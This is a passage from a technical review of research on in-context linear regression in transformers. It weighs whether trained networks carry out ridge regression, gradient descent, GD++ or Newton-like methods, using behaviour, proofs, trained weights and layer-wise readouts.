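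1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ

of the least squares value in that direction. Ridge regression reaches the fraction

s/(s + λ)

*Comparing Classes of Estimators* (Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini, 2021) puts both methods into this common form. It also restates the known result that, if the true weights have no preferred direction, no method of this form has a lower expected error than ridge regression with the right penalty.

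Now compare ridge regression with λ = 1 and two gradient steps with η = 0.3.

| s | Ridge regression | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| 1.2 | 0.545 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.909 | −3 |

In one two-dimensional example, S has eigenvalues 0.8 and 1.2, and the coordinates of w and of the query are independent with mean zero and variance one. Without noise, the mean squared gap between the two predictions is the sum of the squared differences in the first two rows, about 0.0025, while the outputs have a variance of 2. Akyürek and colleagues divide the squared gap by d, which here gives 0.00125. Their network's gap from least squares was below 0.01, a threshold eight times as large.

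The third row shows how much a test depends on its prompts. At s = 10, each gradient step overshoots and doubles the distance from the solution, so after two steps the estimate has the wrong sign and is three times the right size. The two procedures give similar predictions on prompts with eigenvalues near 1, but a few prompts with large eigenvalues would distinguish them, which is one reason for the experiments on shifted inputs.

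The resemblance is not an accident of these numbers. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that, if the step size is small enough, every iterate of gradient descent is the exact solution of a ridge-like problem in which the penalty differs by direction. Equating the two fractions gives the penalty:

s / ((1 − ηs)⁻ᵏ − 1)

In the example, the penalty is 1.09 in the direction with s = 0.8 and 0.83 in the direction with s = 1.2, instead of 1 in both. So "gradient descent for two steps" and "least squares with these penalties" describe the same function of the data, but only the first describes a process for computing it.

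Ali and colleagues also study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which reaches the fraction 1 − e^(−st) at time t. For a given t, no λ makes this equal to ridge regression's s/(s + λ) for every s. Yet with λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of gradient flow's weight vector is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. When both methods are optimally tuned and the error is averaged over true weights with no preferred direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. Comparing errors would therefore distinguish the two methods even less reliably than comparing predictions.

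Gradient flow also gives ridge regression exactly if it runs for a random time t, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λ, and the results are averaged. The mean of e^(−st) is λ/(λ + s), so the mean of 1 − e^(−st) is s/(s + λ), as in ridge regression. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, interprets this known identity as gradient flow that keeps returning to zero at random moments. Only exponentially distributed intervals between returns give ridge regression for every possible s. But Jolakoski notes that a single dataset has only finitely many eigenvalues, so another distribution could in principle match ridge regression at all of them.

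Given these results, networks in the middle phase of the depth experiment might be running the same algorithm as one-layer networks, but for more steps. Akyürek and colleagues found that these networks, which had two to four layers, were closest to ridge regression, even though ridge regression is not optimal on the noiseless data they used. But they compared the networks with only two forms of gradient descent, a single step and a single pass through the examples. A network that took one gradient step per layer would take two to four steps, and its predictions could well have been closest to ridge regression too.

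### The same match without attention

Networks without attention can also agree with ridge regression, which suggests that this agreement is not a sign of a procedure that attention makes possible. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained transformers and two kinds of network without attention. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are plain feed-forward networks that receive the whole prompt as one long vector. MLP-Mixers alternate between feed-forward layers that combine tokens and layers that combine the coordinates within a token. On regression with 8 coordinates, all three came close to the error of the best ridge predictor with enough training compute. The plain MLPs failed with more than 26 examples, while the Mixers stayed near the optimum even with very long prompts.

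This weakens any inference from the match to attention, but it doesn't show that the networks work differently inside, because an MLP with enough layers might also approximate gradient steps. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) provides a clearer case because it uses kernel regression, whose procedure is known. Kernel regression stores its training prompts. For a new prompt, it computes a fixed measure of similarity to each stored prompt and adds up the results, weighted by coefficients set during training. It doesn't form and revise an estimate of w for the new prompt.

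Over a middle range of training-set sizes, kernel regression still approaches the ridge prediction on rules it has not seen. Turnbull and Simon attribute this to kernel regression learning simple polynomials of the numbers in the prompt before complicated ones. The useful polynomial of degree three is, up to a constant, the prediction of one gradient step from zero. When there are many examples and the inputs have no preferred direction, S is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so one well-scaled step is already close to ridge regression. For L examples in d dimensions, the polynomial recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the ridge solution, which is 0.64 for 16 examples in 8 dimensions and 0.96 for 96 examples in 3 dimensions.

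Kernel regression's match is looser than a transformer's, so it does not explain differences below 0.01. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) also reports a looser match, for a network modeled on biological neurons. That network stays about 17 to 18 per cent short of the best ridge predictor, while a transformer comes within about 1 per cent in 25 dimensions. The kernel result does show that a model can approach ridge regression on new rules without solving a regression problem step by step.

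### What behavior can settle

Outputs are much better evidence when the hypotheses predict different outputs. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used outputs to decide between two functions that a transformer might compute, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew a fixed pool of M weight vectors and generated every training prompt from one of them. The problems had 8 coordinates, up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25.

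For this training distribution ridge regression is no longer optimal. The lowest loss belongs to a memorizing predictor, which takes a weighted average of the stored vectors. Each vector's weight is proportional to

exp(−(its squared error on the examples)/(2σ²))

Suppose the pool contains only the vectors (2, −1) and (1, 0), and a prompt comes from a new rule, w = (0, 3). For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs without noise are 0 and 3. The stored vectors have total squared errors of 8 and 5 on these examples, so with σ² = 0.25 the memorizing predictor puts nearly all its weight on (1, 0). For the query (3, 2), the right answer is 6. The memorizing predictor gives 3.0 and ridge regression with λ = 0.25 gives 5.4, a gap large enough to see without careful averaging.

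Raventós and colleagues found that with up to about 64 vectors in the pool, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new rules. With larger pools it moved toward ridge regression, and it did so at much smaller pool sizes than the memorizing predictor did. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors, more training generally made the transformer's predictions more like those of the memorizing predictor, while above it, more training made them more like those of ridge regression.

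The training loss cannot explain this last result, because it favored the memorizing predictor throughout. The match with ridge regression above the threshold is therefore a discovery about which function the network computes, not just a sign of successful training. Raventós and colleagues call the change an algorithmic phase transition, but they say that they did not study the mechanism and that more experiments are needed to show that trained transformers match the proposed constructions for gradient descent.

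Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*) found a similar transition when they restricted the direction of the training rules instead of their number. They drew w from a cap on the surface of a sphere in 10 dimensions. Transformers trained on caps that reached less than about 120 degrees from the center did well only on rules inside the cap. Those trained on wider caps did equally well over the whole sphere, with errors similar to those of least squares. With noisy outputs, the transition moved to about 135 degrees. Here too, an optimal predictor for the training distribution would use only rules inside the cap.

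Why the networks leave the optimum is still in dispute, and comparing outputs does not settle it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor and the ridge predictor. The weight depends on how much better memorization fits the training data and how much more complex it is. With three fitted parameters, and without using the network's weights, this model reproduced transformers' predictions on linear regression with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. It also implies that networks can drift slowly toward memorization even with very diverse training data. Wurgaft and colleagues observed such a drift in a related task, estimating the proportions of colored balls in an urn, and present it as evidence against part of what Raventós and colleagues claimed.

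Turnbull and Simon explain the same sequence, first ridge regression and then memorization, without two competing predictors. In their account, a single function gains higher-degree terms during training, and the ridge-like stage is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. The extra terms depend on how the pool of rules departs from a normal distribution. To test this, they trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 rules with the same mean and covariance, and varied the fourth cumulant, which measures one kind of departure from normality. Reducing it to 0.3 times its usual size delayed memorization. When they removed it, the network stayed close to ridge regression throughout training, although the number of rules was the same.

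That experiment is good evidence about what triggers memorization, but it doesn't show whether a half-trained network computes two predictions and mixes them or computes a single prediction directly. The average of two functions is itself a function, which a network could compute directly. A model that fits the network's outputs with an R² of 0.97 can therefore be accurate even if no part of the network computes either of the two predictions separately.

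With a different task, researchers can answer some questions about procedure from outputs. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compared one-layer and many-layer networks that were allowed to pass the same total amount of information between tokens. In theory, the deeper networks have no advantage when prompts are very long and weights are normally distributed. The result of one layer doesn't change which measurement of w is best in the next, so a network can take all the measurements at once. Raj and Reddy then drew w from a tree, in which each rule is a weighted sum of the coordinates along a path from the root to a leaf. On this task a network does better if the result of one layer determines what the next layer measures, and trained networks with linear attention showed the predicted advantage of depth. Most of the regression experiments use normally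 distributed weights, so they can't detect this difference.

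## Evidence from proofs and weights in linear transformers

A network with linear self-attention is simple enough for researchers to examine directly how it computes its predictions, which they can't determine from the predictions alone. They can design weights that carry out gradient descent, prove which weights give the lowest training loss, and check whether training finds the same weights. For a single layer, the designed, optimal and trained weights agree almost perfectly. The agreement weakens as the networks become more like ordinary transformers.

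### A gradient step that changes the targets

The construction of von Oswald and colleagues uses the form of gradient descent that updates the targets instead of the weights. A step from w₀ changes the weight vector by

Δw = (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ) xᵢ

so the error on example j becomes

yⱼ − (w₀ + Δw)·xⱼ = (yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ) − w₀·xⱼ

The right side is the error that the old vector w₀ would make if the target were yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ. Subtracting Δw·xⱼ from every target therefore has the same effect on the errors as adding Δw to the weights.

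An attention layer can make this change because it adds its output to every token. Let token i be (xᵢ, yᵢ). The key and query matrices keep x and discard y, so qⱼ·kᵢ = xᵢ·xⱼ. The value matrix turns token i into (0, w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ), the negative of its current error, and the output matrix multiplies this by η/n. The last entry of token j then receives

(η/n) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = −Δw·xⱼ

which is the required change. The query token goes in as (x′, −w₀·x′) and comes out with −(w₀ + Δw)·x′ in its last entry, so reversing the sign gives the prediction.

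With w₀ = 0 and η = 1, two such layers change the last entries of the tokens in the small prompt like this:

| Token | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Example (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Query (3, 2) | 0 | −5.5 | −3.75 |

The predictions are 5.5 and 3.75, as in the gradient-descent series from the first section, and the entries for the examples are the remaining errors. No token ever holds the weight vectors (1.5, 0.5) and (1.25, 0). *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls this view of gradient descent unnatural to work with, but it makes the layers easy to stack, because the data is in the same positions for every layer. A mask has to exclude the query token from the examples. The mask makes no difference in the first layer, where the query's last entry is 0, but without it the second layer would treat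 the query as an example with the target −5.5.

### Designs for other algorithms

There are designs for Newton's method and for fitting a line in closed form, and Akyürek and colleagues give one for Sherman–Morrison updates. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, mention further designs for ridge regression and for the Lasso, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares. So the existence of a design for gradient descent does not favor it over these other methods.

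Gradient descent may be the simplest method to build, but training may not prefer it, because it needs more steps than Newton's method. Each gradient step takes one layer in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, but a chain of layers with feed-forward networks in the one Akyürek and colleagues designed. For one per cent accuracy on the small prompt, gradient descent would need 21 layers and Newton's method 14, at two linear layers per Newton iteration.

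The one-layer design is more useful as a prediction because it specifies every entry of the layer's two relevant matrix products, up to a scale factor. Researchers can therefore check it against the weights of a trained network.

### What the optimality theorems prove

A single layer of linear attention has few useful options. For a given set of examples, its prediction is x′·u, where

u = ASp + cAXᵀy + (p·Xᵀy)b + c|y|²b

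The matrix A, the vectors p and b and the number c come from the layer's weights and are the same for every prompt. If every output in the prompt changed sign, the right answer would also change sign, but the first and last terms would not. When w and −w are equally likely, these two terms only add error, so the best layer omits them. The other two terms combine into a fixed matrix times Xᵀy, which is a preconditioned gradient step from zero whatever the matrix is. If the inputs and rules also have no preferred direction, the best matrix only rescales Xᵀy, which makes the step plain gradient descent.

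*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* uses a similar symmetry argument to prove that, for noisy data, the lowest-loss linear layer performs one step of gradient descent. Ridge regression would have a lower loss, but it requires inverting S + λI, which one linear layer cannot do. For noiseless data, Ahn and colleagues found that the best step size is n/(n + d + 1), or about 0.66 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They proved a similar result for attention that applies a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero.

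Suppose instead that the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the other. With many examples, a plain step with η = 1 estimates the first weight as four times its true value and gets the second right. A smaller step size would fix the first weight and spoil the second. Ahn and colleagues proved that the optimal layer uses a separate step size for each direction,

n / ((n + 1)λ + Λ)

where λ is the variance in that direction and Λ is the sum of the variances. With 20 examples, the two step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77. As the number of examples grows, they approach 1/4 and 1, the inverse variances. With fewer examples the steps are shorter, which has an effect like the penalty in ridge regression.

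These theorems identify the weights with the lowest loss, which training might not find. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that, for one linear layer, gradient flow on the average loss over all possible prompts reaches the global minimum from suitable random starting weights, even though the loss is not convex. The learned preconditioner is fitted to the training inputs, so the layer's predictions are wrong when the covariance of the inputs changes. If their variance doubles, the predictions become roughly twice as large as they should be. Training on prompts with varied covariances did not fix this in the linear layer, but larger nonlinear transformers were less affected.

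The theorems for several layers are weaker. Ahn and colleagues fixed most of the weights so that each layer could change only the targets. Every network of this form runs preconditioned gradient descent, so the theorems concern only which preconditioners training favors. For two layers, with symmetric preconditioners and inputs that have no preferred direction, they proved that some global minimum has a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they proved only that the slope of the loss is zero or arbitrarily close to zero at some points where each preconditioner is a multiple of the inverse input covariance. These critical points need not be minima, and Ahn and colleagues showed that the loss can have other critical points.

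They then trained three-layer networks of this form on problems with 5 coordinates and 20 examples. Over five runs, the loss fell almost to zero and the weights approached the predicted critical point. The preconditioners did not move toward a multiple of the identity matrix, so the networks were not running plain gradient descent.

Whether one gradient step is optimal also depends on the training task. Language models learn to predict every next token in a sequence, which is called autoregressive training. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies one linear layer that learns this way. (A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that is itself an optimizer.) In the training sequences, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a hidden diagonal matrix W, whose diagonal entries all have absolute value 1. Gradient flow converges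 to weights that implement one gradient step for estimating W if the layer's weights start in a suitable diagonal form and the coordinates of the first vector are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments.

The resulting network can still predict badly. When the first vector is normally distributed, the prediction for each coordinate is on average only a fifth of the right value, however long the sequence. Multiplying by W never changes the size of a coordinate, so if a coordinate starts with size r, one gradient step gives the right value times r² times the step size. The correct step size would be 1/r², which differs from sequence to sequence, but the layer has to use the same step size for every sequence. If the first vector's coordinates have variance σ², training sets the step size to 1/(5σ²). Since r² averages σ², this gives the factor of one fifth.

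Zheng and colleagues also studied sequences that all start from a vector of ones, which violates their condition on the first vector. They proved that gradient flow then does not converge to weights that implement a plain gradient step. In simulations, it produced dense matrices with strong diagonals, which they interpret as a form of preconditioned gradient descent. When they held the off-diagonal entries fixed during training, the model again learned the plain step. They expect that, in general, training will not produce plain gradient descent when their condition does not hold.

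### Comparing trained weights with the design

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on noiseless problems with 10 coordinates and 10 examples. They generated new problems at every training step, drawing w from a standard normal distribution and each input coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1. For comparison, they used the designed layer with w₀ = 0 and chose its step size, the only adjustable number, to minimize the loss on 10,000 problems.

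On 10,000 validation problems, the two layers made almost the same predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the layers' sensitivities, which are the derivatives of their predictions with respect to the query. Garg and colleagues used the same derivatives to find a network's effective weight vector. The cosine similarity between the two layers' sensitivity vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was almost exactly 1.

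The trained layer and the gradient step agree even in their large errors. With these inputs, the best single gradient step removes only about half of the squared error of always predicting zero, while least squares would solve the same problems exactly. Good performance therefore cannot explain the match, although it could explain why some networks agree with ridge regression.

The most direct evidence comes from the weights. A layer's output depends only on the product of its key and query matrices and the product of its output and value matrices, so doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the trained products to correct for this, and found that they looked the same as the ones designed to run gradient descent. They also averaged the two sets of weights, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both originals.

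The last test is demanding because averaging two sets of weights that compute the same function usually gives a different function. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both have the product 1, but their average, (2.5, 0.625), has a product of about 1.56. Averaging works in the trained layer because its weights, once rescaled, are nearly the same as the designed ones.

Since the weights match, the outputs should match on any input, even kinds absent from training. Von Oswald and colleagues confirmed this by widening the range of the inputs, enlarging w, and drawing inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The trained layer and the gradient step performed alike. Both quickly lost accuracy on larger inputs, because a step size tuned for smaller inputs overshoots on larger ones.

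The match required varied training data. When von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on a fixed set of problems, it failed to align with gradient descent if the set was very small, but aligned almost perfectly if the set had more than 2,048 problems.

They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Without adjustment, both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged. When each update was multiplied by 0.75, both steadily reduced the loss over 50 steps, along the same curve. Repeated application tests more than a single step from zero, which can be described equally well in several ways, because later steps must respond to the remaining errors.

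But training did not optimize the layer to correct errors in this way, because the loss depended only on the query token and not on what the layer did to the examples' targets. The targets turned into remaining errors because attention updates all tokens in the same way and the experimenters reversed the sign when reading the prediction. Without that reversal, the best layer would have added its predictions to the targets instead of subtracting them, and repeating the layer would not have been gradient descent.

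The narrow range of functions the layer can compute also limits what the one-layer match can show. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that the lowest-loss linear layer still carries out one gradient step for linear regression when trained on nonlinear targets, such as the outputs of neural networks with random weights. This is probably because the architecture cannot use anything more complex in the outputs. The trained weights are therefore very good evidence about what this layer computes, but weak evidence that transformers able to compute more functions would learn gradient descent.

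### More layers

With more than one layer, trained networks outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, and their predictions moved away from those of gradient descent as training went on. Von Oswald and colleagues found that GD++ described them much better. It changes the targets as before, but also replaces each input x by

(I − γS)x

where γ is a small positive number. In a direction where S has the eigenvalue s, this changes the eigenvalue to s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.1, for example, eigenvalues of 2 and 6 become 1.28 and 0.96. Their ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, so one step size now suits both directions and the next gradient step makes more progress. A linear attention layer can carry out both changes at once, with one extra block in its value matrix.

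| Trained network | Closest description | Tuned numbers | Effect of averaging the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | One plain gradient step | 1 | Loss unchanged |
| One layer applied twice | Two steps of GD++ | 2 | Loss unchanged |
| Five separate layers | Five steps of GD++ | 10 | Loss usually rises |

GD++ needed a separate step size and γ for each layer of the five-layer network. With these ten numbers tuned, it matched the network's predictions almost perfectly on ordinary problems, but less well on inputs far from the training range. Twelve-layer networks with feed-forward blocks and four linear heads per layer also made predictions close to those of GD++.

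Because averaging fails, the weights can't be compared directly. This doesn't prove that the five-layer network uses another algorithm, since its layers can compensate for each other's scaling in more ways than the simple correction allows for. Von Oswald and colleagues left the search for a better correction to later work. Until someone finds one, the case for GD++ in this network rests mainly on matching outputs, and five layers can compute many more functions than a single layer can. The output of one linear layer is a polynomial of degree three in the numbers in the prompt, and each further layer can triple the degree, so five layers can reach degree 243.

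### Linearity and fitted parameters

One objection is that this evidence is strong only because it is restricted to linear attention. One linear layer can represent only a small family of functions, which includes a gradient step. Finding that step in a trained layer is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about the softmax networks that people actually use. Also, when plain gradient descent stopped fitting, von Oswald and colleagues turned to an unfamiliar algorithm with adjustable parameters, which may fit only because they designed it to.

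The first part of the objection is right about what the one-layer result can support, but it slightly exaggerates how simple the layer is. The layer is linear only in the query. It forms the linear function it applies to the query from the examples, and that is the learning the experiment is about. Still, this doesn't show that the result carries over to other architectures.

The second part, that GD++ appears with two layers but not with one despite being the better method, has a better answer. A layer that transforms the inputs helps only the layers after it. In a one-layer network, the transformation would come too late to affect the prediction, so GD++ would give the same output as plain gradient descent and would not lower the training loss any further.

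The ten tuned parameters are also few compared with the matrix entries they describe. Each token has 11 entries (10 coordinates and one output), so the two matrix products per layer add up to 1,210 entries over five layers. Reproducing such a network's predictions on thousands of new problems with ten numbers is a large compression.

Von Oswald and colleagues also compared their values of γ with a separate calculation of the values that would best even out the eigenvalues of S. In networks that apply one layer twice, trained with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples per prompt, they found values of 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029, respectively. These were close to the calculated values, though slightly below them.

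Ahn and colleagues give the best reply, arriving at GD++ by analyzing the training loss instead of fitting outputs. They restricted the weights but let each layer transform the inputs as well as the targets, and proved that the loss has critical points at which the network runs a generalized GD++. When the inputs have no preferred direction, this algorithm is GD++ up to the step sizes. In three-layer networks trained under the same restriction, the loss approached zero and the weights took the predicted form. The step sizes also grew from layer to layer, as expected if each layer makes the inputs easier to work with.

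This shows that GD++ is more than a convenient fit, but some doubt remains. Ahn and colleagues fixed at zero the weights that would mix inputs with targets, so their networks had fewer alternatives to GD++ than those of von Oswald and colleagues. In unrestricted networks with separate layers, another algorithm with about as many tuned parameters might match the predictions equally well.

### Softmax attention

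With softmax, the match is worse even for one layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not reach the accuracy of one gradient step, and its sensitivities aligned much less well with those of the step. One reason can be seen when the attention scores are small, so that eᶻ is close to 1 + z. The head then adds the average output of the examples to a term like the gradient step, and this average makes the prediction worse because it does not depend on the query.

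A second head can subtract the unwanted part. Suppose two heads use the scores βxᵢ·x′ and −βxᵢ·x′, and the layer takes the difference of their outputs. For small β, this is approximately

(2β/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ·x′)

where ȳ is the average output. This is a gradient step from zero after subtracting the average from the outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation in the weights of a trained two-head layer. Its predictions were much closer to gradient descent than those of one head, but not as close as those of linear attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that training from random weights consistently produces one positive and one negative head, and that together they approximate what the paper calls a debiased gradient descent predictor. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the heads learn a preconditioned version.

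Softmax attention also becomes closer to linear attention when prompts are very long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this to extend the convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues to a softmax layer with infinitely long prompts. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that, in the same limit, a single head's output points in the same direction as one gradient step starting from zero.

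For normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and covariance Σ, weighting the inputs by exp(x·x′) moves their mean to Σx′. The weighted average of the outputs w·x is then w·Σx′, which is what one gradient step from zero with η = 1 would predict from unlimited data. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* concludes that the head is a step of gradient descent. But this is again only a single step from zero, and "covariance readout" describes it equally well.

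Layer normalization lowered both accuracy and alignment in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, although the normalized networks did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training. A feed-forward network can transform the inputs before a linear attention layer, which can then take a gradient step on the transformed inputs. This allows the whole network to fit curves. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a network on sine waves and compared it with one that had the designed attention layer. The two networks made very similar initial and final predictions. However, the comparison network also had a trained feed-forward part, so only its last step, the attention layer, was designed to take a gradient step.

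Softmax did help combine each x with its y when the two come in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer networks on such data, with softmax in the first layer because they could not train the network with linear attention there. The trained networks matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output for each token began to depend strongly on the next token. This suggests that the first layer copies each y into the token of its x, and that the second takes the gradient step.

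### Other starting points and other losses

Most of the theorems assume that the weight vectors average to zero across training problems, which makes zero the natural starting point. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, examined what happens without that assumption. If the weight vectors have mean μ, gradient descent should start from μ, and one step predicts

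μ·x′ + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μ·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x′)

A linear layer can compute the sum, but the first term, μ·x′, does not depend on the examples, and attention can only add sums over examples to the query token. If the query token starts as (x′, 0), the network therefore cannot compute μ·x′ exactly. Xie and colleagues found that additional heads cannot remove the resulting error. Putting an initial guess in the query token fixes this, as the original design does with −w₀·x′.

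*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that, with such a guess in place, a stack of linear layers can carry out several preconditioned gradient steps from any initial weight vector. Whether a trained network does gradient descent can therefore depend on what its designers put in a single entry of the input.

The choice of loss matters as well. Zhang and Cao studied classification, where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and the goal is to find a vector θ for which θ·xᵢ has the same sign as yᵢ. With zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, they used the exponential loss

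L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ)

Its gradient is the average of −exp(−θ·zᵢ)zᵢ. Dividing by the loss gives

∇L/L = −Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σᵣ exp(−θ·zᵣ)

The coefficients aᵢ are the same as those of softmax attention, so a softmax head can take an exact step of normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the loss. In this design, one token holds the current θ, and each layer updates it. The coefficients depend on how well the current θ classifies each example, so errors affect the update from the first step onward, and θ can start from any value.

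Zhang and Cao then trained one such layer to copy a teacher that takes a plain gradient step, α∇L, where α is the step size and L is the loss. They proved that, with enough examples and normally distributed inputs, training instead converges to normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the loss. The layer can't copy the teacher exactly because its coefficients must sum to one. Its step after training is approximately α exp(σ²/2)∇L/L, where σ² is the variance of each input coordinate.

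The factor exp(σ²/2) is the typical value of the loss at the random starting vectors used in training. The layer in effect uses this constant in place of the current prompt's loss. On typical prompts it takes nearly the same step as its teacher, but if the loss is three times its typical value, the teacher's step is three times as long as the layer's.

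## Evidence from the state of successive layers

The weights of a network with softmax attention and many layers are hard to interpret, but researchers can instead measure how close the network is to the answer after each layer. This can distinguish procedures that reach the same answer at different speeds. Iterative Newton, for example, reaches high accuracy in far fewer steps than gradient descent. If every layer did the same number of steps, a network running gradient descent would improve much more gradually than one running Iterative Newton.

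### A prediction from every layer

A transformer trained on regression computes its prediction by applying a readout to its last layer's state. The readout here is a weighted sum of the numbers in the query token, plus a constant. To get predictions from earlier layers too, Fu and colleagues trained a separate readout for each of their network's 12 layers and left all other weights unchanged. The predictions became more accurate with depth.

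They compared each layer with textbook algorithms in two ways. For similarity of errors, they listed a method's errors at every position in a prompt and took the cosine between two methods' lists. For similarity of induced weights, they took the cosine between the two methods' implicit weight vectors, which they fitted to predictions as Akyürek and colleagues had done. They then paired each layer with the number of iterations that gave the highest similarity. For errors, the pairs were:

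| Layer | Iterative Newton | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | between 1 and 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | about 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 to 18 | about 200 |
| 9 | 20 | 37 or more | 900 or more |

(Conjugate gradient is a faster relative of gradient descent. It chooses the direction and length of each step to suit the current prompt, but never builds an inverse of S.)

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations. To match this progress, gradient descent would need about 200 extra steps for layer 8 and about 500 more for layer 9. After that, the network and both algorithms are so close to the least-squares solution that comparing them is no longer informative.

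Fu and colleagues claim that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss, which for least squares is given by S. They do not conclude that it runs Newton's method in particular, since they found a similar steady match with BFGS, which builds up an approximate inverse from successive gradients.

In a further experiment, the inputs had variance 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other ten. The directions changed with every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could have evened out the inputs. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on these inputs, but a transformer trained on such prompts still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before.

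Gradient descent with a fixed schedule of step sizes is harder to rule out. As prompts get longer, the eigenvalues of S/n approach 100 and 1. In the limit, two gradient steps, with step sizes 1/100 and 1, would solve the problem whatever the directions of the eigenvectors. With at most 40 examples, the eigenvalues are too scattered for two steps to be enough, but a well-tuned schedule would still need far fewer than 2,000.

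The Newton and gradient-descent columns in the table are also not independent evidence. In a direction where S has the eigenvalue s, Newton's method started from αS leaves a fraction

(1 − αs²)^(2^k)

of the error after k iterations. With α close to its upper limit, this is small once 2^k is well above (s_max/s)², where s_max is the largest eigenvalue. Gradient descent gets equally far once its number of steps is well above s_max/s. So k Newton iterations are worth roughly 2^(k/2) gradient steps, which is 128 for 14 iterations and 1,024 for 20, not far from the values in the table. Any network that gains a constant number of Newton iterations per layer will appear to gain gradient steps exponentially.

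### Counting layers against known designs

The trained network cannot be following Fu and colleagues' design for Newton's method, which uses three layers for setup, one for each iteration and five to produce the prediction. Twelve layers would have room for only four iterations, but the trained network matches about 20.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), Hagiwara's paper on fitting lines, applies the same kind of count to gradient descent. A two-layer network in the paper was about as accurate as four gradient steps, but a known design needs three layers to run two steps. The paper concludes that the network seems too simple to run four steps that way. A companion paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), acknowledges that the closed-form design does not fully reproduce the trained network's output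 either, so the network must also use some other mechanism.

Counts like these are good evidence against a particular design but weaker evidence against an algorithm, because another design for the same algorithm might do more in each layer.

### A fast variant of gradient descent

Fu and colleagues presented their result as evidence against gradient descent. But GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer, is just as fast. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that with suitable settings it reaches an error of ε in a number of steps that grows as

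log κ + log log(1/ε)

where κ is the condition number of S. Newton's method has the same rate.

The proof uses the transformation to make the problem easy before solving it. Each layer changes an eigenvalue s to s(1 − γs)². If γ is 1/(3s_max), the condition number becomes

κ · (4/9) / (1 − 1/(3κ))²

Each transformation cuts a large condition number by more than half and reduces one close to 1, 1 + δ, to about 1 + ¾δ². Starting from 100, the condition number falls to 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07, 1.003 and 1.00001. After nine transformations, S is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, and one gradient step gives nearly the exact answer. The proof guarantees an error below 0.0001 times the lengths of the query and the solution. Plain gradient descent with the best constant step size needs about 460 steps for the same guarantee.

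Training can find settings about this good. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear networks restricted to the form of GD++ on noiseless problems with 10 coordinates and 20 examples. With one to five layers, the losses were 1.8, 0.34, 0.019, 0.0001 and 0.0000001, respectively. Networks with unrestricted weights did about equally well. Each loss comes from a separate network trained at that depth, so none depends on a retrained readout.

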